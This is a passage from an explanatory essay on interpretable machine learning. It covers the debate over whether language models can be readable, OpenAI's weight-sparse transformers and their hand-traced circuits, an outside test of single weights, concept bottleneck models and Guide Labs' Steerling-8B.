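Participants in the surveys saw the random forest, not XGBoost. On the education data, the forest scored 0.70, the same as the linear regression that participants saw. The black box that people found easy to predict was no better than the best readable model in the same survey at choosing whom to tutor or which houses to inspect, although Bell and colleagues present black boxes as potentially both the most accurate and the most explainable models.

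## Readable structure in language models

Every model on those leaderboards starts from a table whose columns already have names. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts from text and forms its own features in training. These features have no names and are spread over billions of numbers, so a glass-box language model would need readable features as well as a readable way of combining them. People disagree about whether that is possible at a useful size, and a few groups have tried to build one.

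### The dispute over inscrutable matrices

A neural network's weights are stored in matrices, or large tables of numbers. People in debates about AI safety often call them "giant inscrutable matrices". They say the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others believe advanced AI should be made of something more readable.

One defence of this view borrows a rule of thumb from computer security. Programmers can often prove that software is secure if they write it in a restricted, well-designed language, but proving even a little about an arbitrary program downloaded from the internet is very hard. By the same reasoning, researchers should restrict how they build AI systems instead of trying to make sense of whatever training produces.

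One hope was that a learning program would store what it learned in a known format, so that people could find a particular concept or goal among a billion others. This was more plausible than having programmers type in every fact, such as that tyres are usually black, which nobody in the debate expects. The expert systems of the 1980s relied on hand-written rules and failed.

A 2023 essay on an alignment forum argued in response that much more readable designs probably don't exist. It argues that general intelligence seems to need huge numbers of simple connected units, because every intelligent animal has them and neural networks quickly overtook decades of specialised programs for speech, translation and vision. The essay calls matrices the easiest to read of the systems of this kind that already work, since anyone with the file can look up any number and repeat any calculation, while measuring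 the connections in a living brain is a massive undertaking. It attributes the remaining difficulty to the subject matter, arguing that human writing covers everything that exists or could exist, so any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 will be hard to understand at first, whatever it is made of.

The comparison with brains is the weakest part of the argument that language models can't be readable. As one commenter pointed out, evolution never favoured brains that people could read, so our difficulty in reading them is little evidence that readable ones are impossible. The argument from subject matter is better, because a model that can discuss chess, tax law and Portuguese has to contain a great deal, and no design will make all of that fit on a page.

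A large model can still be organized into distinct parts. The same commenter wanted AI systems to keep their model of the world and their goals in separate data structures, which would be better than mixing them even if each were unreadable. Another blamed dense matrices, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, because they make it hard to check that one unit does *not* affect another. A third agreed with the essay's main claim but thought that the structure of neural networks adds difficulties of its own, such as superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

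Another participant imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand in neat, well-commented code. It would have a chess engine, a program that counts syllables, and a giant list of facts, including "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed this to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would appear in its poems about Canada. Anyone could read any part of it. It is an open question whether anyone could build it, and even if someone did, a single poem might depend on thousands of facts and several programs at once.

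Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, doubted that readable parts would be enough. He guessed that a human-level system trained only for capability, if rewritten as pseudocode (a program in plain language), would have too many interacting modules for any team to understand. The number of interactions can grow much faster than the number of modules. A thousand modules form 499,500 pairs, so a team that understood every module might still have most of the interactions left to study.

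His guess concerns systems trained only for capability. The defender of structural understanding in the discussion of the chess program thought that training could also push a system towards a simple structure, and that few people had seriously tried this. He added that people need to understand only the intelligent machines they build, not every possible one. His critic replied that simple theories of intelligence take far too much computation to use. He said that a working system consists largely of tricks for saving computation, and that people would have to understand those tricks.

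### Forcing most connections to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested one way to push a model towards a simpler structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. A zero weight means there is no connection, so a reader can ignore it.

Their models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel. Some layers process each token separately, while others contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer adds its results to the lists, and the model uses the last token's final list to score every possible next token.

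After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with no zeros and gradually increases their share, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The program also allows only about a quarter of the units to be active at once. The models learned from Python code that versions of GPT-4 wrote, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

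Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a separate program searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the model did that task very badly. The sparse model was much easier to analyze even though both models had learned Python about equally well. This counts against the claim that the difficulty of understanding a model comes from the subject matter and hardly at all from the model's structure.

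### How one circuit closes a string

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues traced three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest one selects the quotation mark that closes a Python string. Python allows text in single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. Given `print("hello`, for example, the model must predict whether a double or a single quotation mark comes before the closing bracket.

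The first step happens in an early layer, at the token that opens the string. One neuron is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it works as a quote detector. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

The second step happens in a later attention head, at the last token. An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far:

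$$\text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}}$$

Here the query q is a number from the last token, and each token j supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The key determines how much weight the token's value gets in the average. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 1, the opening token has a key of 6, and twenty other tokens have keys and values of 0. The opening token then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the weight. Suppose also that its value is 1 if it is a double mark and −1 if it is a single mark, so the output is 0.95 or −0.95 respectively. A positive output raises the score of the double mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single mark.

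The whole mechanism uses 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. It treats the query as a constant. To test this simplification, the researchers fixed the query across all kinds of training text, which increased the model's loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero increased the loss by 0.000147, so the simplification is good but not perfect. Some of the nodes, though not all, had the same clear meaning outside the task.

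For one output, the circuit gives a contrastive reason. The model produced a double quotation mark because the string opened with one, and it would have produced a single mark if the string had opened with that instead. Changing the opening mark and rerunning the model would show this too, but reading the circuit also shows how the model produces the mark, which can reveal what it will do with untested inputs.

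The second circuit, for example, decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among forty tokens they average only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close just one.

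Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also made the model close a simple list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Reading the circuit led to a correct prediction about a whole class of inputs, even for models whose mechanisms nobody had examined. Like the designers of the apartment model, these researchers had time to study the mechanism and look for its weaknesses.

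The third circuit keeps track of whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues call this computation only partly interpretable.

### What sparsity costs

The three circuits also give some support to Wei Dai's worry. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task, though counting brackets is one of the easier things a programmer does. They acknowledge that complex behaviour in a more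 capable model would produce extremely large circuits even if everything went well, and that some of it may have no simple description.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Hardware is part of the reason, since an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for dense matrices but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which handle scattered weights better. The researchers expect improvements but no full solution, and say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total number of weights, more zeros make the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the models larger improves both, but nobody has yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

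So the 2023 essay may still be right about the most capable systems, even if it underestimated how much structure matters. When the researchers presented *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on a forum, they called the work "a very ambitious bet".

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They left the dense model unchanged and trained a sparse model to match it, along with "bridges" that translate one model's activity into the other's at each layer. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, and they chose the channel by hand in each case.

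### An outside test of single weights

Tracing three circuits reveals little about the rest of a model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did not choose a task first, and tested whether a short description could specify when a weight matters.

Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. Another language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 possible descriptions, each written as a small program. For instance, one weight from a model trained on simple stories affected predictions near words like "called" and "shouted".

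The test of a description has two parts. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies, and the loss is then 0.002 above normal, the description has recovered 80% of the effect. If they restore it only where the description does *not* apply, the loss should stay high. Say it is 0.009 above normal, so that these places account for 10% of the effect. The score is

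$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse})=\min(0.8,\;0.9)=0.8$$

A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on how much text it can apply to, the description "always" would recover the whole effect.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten further samples |
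|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, which Drori trained in 2026, are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and learned from the same text. On the strictest test, the share of weights with a reliable description is over six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. This supports OpenAI's claim that sparsity helps, and it comes from researchers who didn't build the models. In the first column, descriptions seemed to fit 12% of Pythia's weights, but almost none of them still fit on new text, which is why testing on new text is essential.

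The percentages cover only nonzero weights, since zeros need no description. Of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model, 85% fail the strictest test. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for interpretable weights in sparse models, so the figure depends on how strict the test is. Weights with a large effect passed more often, at a rate of about a quarter in the sparse models. The sample includes only the layers that process each token separately, so the results don't cover attention heads.

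A weight that passes is also only partly understood. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when such a weight matters, while the account of the quotation-mark circuit describes what each part does. Explaining a single output would also require knowing which weights acted together to produce it.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A less demanding approach leaves most of the network unreadable and adds a readable stage near the end. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates how strongly each named concept is present, and a simple formula then computes the prediction from those estimates. A model that sorts restaurant reviews might estimate "friendly service" and "long wait", multiply each estimate by a weight and add the results. This last stage is as readable as the loan score, although the network that produces the estimates is still a black box. A person who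 disagrees with an estimate can change it and see the new prediction.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models that classify or generate text. They report that their classifiers are competitive with black-box models and sometimes outperform them, and that users of the text-generating model can detect harmful concepts and steer the text away from them. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adds a concept layer to a model that generates proteins, so users can control a property of the whole protein while the model still generates the protein one token at a time.

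A bottleneck can also lose information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that accuracy often falls because the list of concepts doesn't cover everything the task requires. This matters less for restaurant reviews than for a general-purpose model, which would need a concept for nearly anything people write about. A second channel can carry what the named concepts miss, but the more it carries, the less the named concepts explain.

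### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters that has both channels. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first model that can trace any token it produces to the input, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

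Like other transformers, Steerling ends with a list of numbers, h, from which it computes a score for each possible token. Before this last step, an extra module splits h into three parts: a weighted sum of known concepts, a weighted sum of concepts that the model formed without labels, and a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave over. Call these three parts p, u and r, and write W_y for the weights that belong to token y. The token's score is then the total of three weighted sums:

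$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot p+W_y\cdot u+W_y\cdot r,\qquad r=h-p-u$$

Suppose the word "goal" scores 7.5 in a match report. Known concepts such as "association football" might contribute 4.7 points, unlabelled concepts 2.0, and the residual 0.8.

Like the terms of a GAM, these contributions add up exactly. But the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts, so the sum would be exact for any set of concepts, even ones with meaningless names. Madsen and colleagues write that the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual contributed most of the sum. They therefore switch the residual off at random during training so that the model learns to rely on the concepts.

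Even when the residual is small, the sum leaves most of the computation unexplained. The module holds 4% of Steerling's parameters, and most of the rest belong to the transformer that computes how active each concept is. Someone who asks why the model wrote "goal" can learn from the sum that "association football" was active, but not why it was active. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the entire model is understandable.

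The contributions must also be compared between words before they explain a choice. A concept that adds two points to every word in the vocabulary has no effect on which word the model picks. To explain why the model wrote "goal" and not "try", one has to subtract each concept's contribution to "try" from its contribution to "goal". With tens of thousands of concepts, a reader would then see only the largest differences, much as doctors would see only six of the readmission model's 4,456 terms.

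### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

The names come from a largely automatic process. A language model assigned about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, and Madsen and colleagues grouped and filtered these tags into a library of concepts. The library has 33,732 entries, including some extra labels for tone and other attributes. A smaller model then labelled the training text. On passages the smaller model had not seen in training, another language model rated its labels 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on average, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The labels are therefore usable, but often fit the text only loosely.

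They also apply to passages of 150 tokens or more, not to single words. If k_{c,t} is the activity of concept c at token t, training treats the concept as present in the passage with probability

$$k_c=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

where t runs over the tokens that the model has to fill in. If there are a hundred of these and the activity is only 0.03 at each, the result is still 95%. Training can therefore succeed for a passage without establishing which words express the concept, although a user who asks about one word needs to know exactly that.

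To test whether the concepts make sense to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. About three people saw each list. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their answers, and that they didn't in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by people scored 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

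This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text, but not that Steerling's internal variables mean the same thing. The variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, which is the report's own example of concept leakage. The arithmetic would still be right, but someone reading the label would miss part of the reason for the output. To discourage leakage, the training program often replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels. The researchers rely on a language model to judge the result in the trained model.

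A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, similarly warns that training a model to produce a readable display could make it look interpretable while the named concepts have no effect on its decisions. This overstates the problem for Steerling, because its concepts are part of the sum that produces each score. Raising or lowering a concept changes the score by an amount that can be calculated in advance. But the transformer may have already determined a word for other reasons before the concepts become active, and the calculation can't rule this out.

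People have to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of new concepts, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These are plausible, but the examples come from the model's developer, and successful examples don't show how many unlabelled concepts can't be described.

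### Accuracy, inputs and training data

The claim about efficiency is more surprising. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They report that the module causes a small loss of efficiency that stays constant as models grow, and that larger models predict the labelled concepts better and rely less on the residual. If other groups confirm this, the module will sacrifice much less efficiency than weight sparsity does. But it also makes less of the model readable, because the weights inside the transformer are no easier to read than before.

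Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to readability, since some of it may come from Steerling's shorter training. The comparison with and without the module is more informative, but both comparisons come from the developer.

The other two kinds of explanation are more modest. To find out which input words mattered, Steerling's developers compare the actual input with one in which words are hidden. Hiding words raises the same problem we saw with Shapley values, which depend on how one treats unknown features. Ordinary models never learn what a missing word means, whereas Steerling is trained throughout to fill in hidden words. The calculation uses integrated gradients, a standard post-hoc method, so the gain comes from Steerling's training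 rather than from anything a person can read in the model.

To trace an output to training data, Steerling finds training passages that resemble it in the model's own representation. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar, not that the model would have written something else without them. Supporting that stronger claim would require estimating the effect of retraining the model without those passages. The index covers about 11 billion passages and takes up 808 gigabytes. It isn't in the public package, and the notebooks Guide Labs supplies cover only concepts and inputs, so outsiders who want to check the tracing to training data have to ask the company for help.
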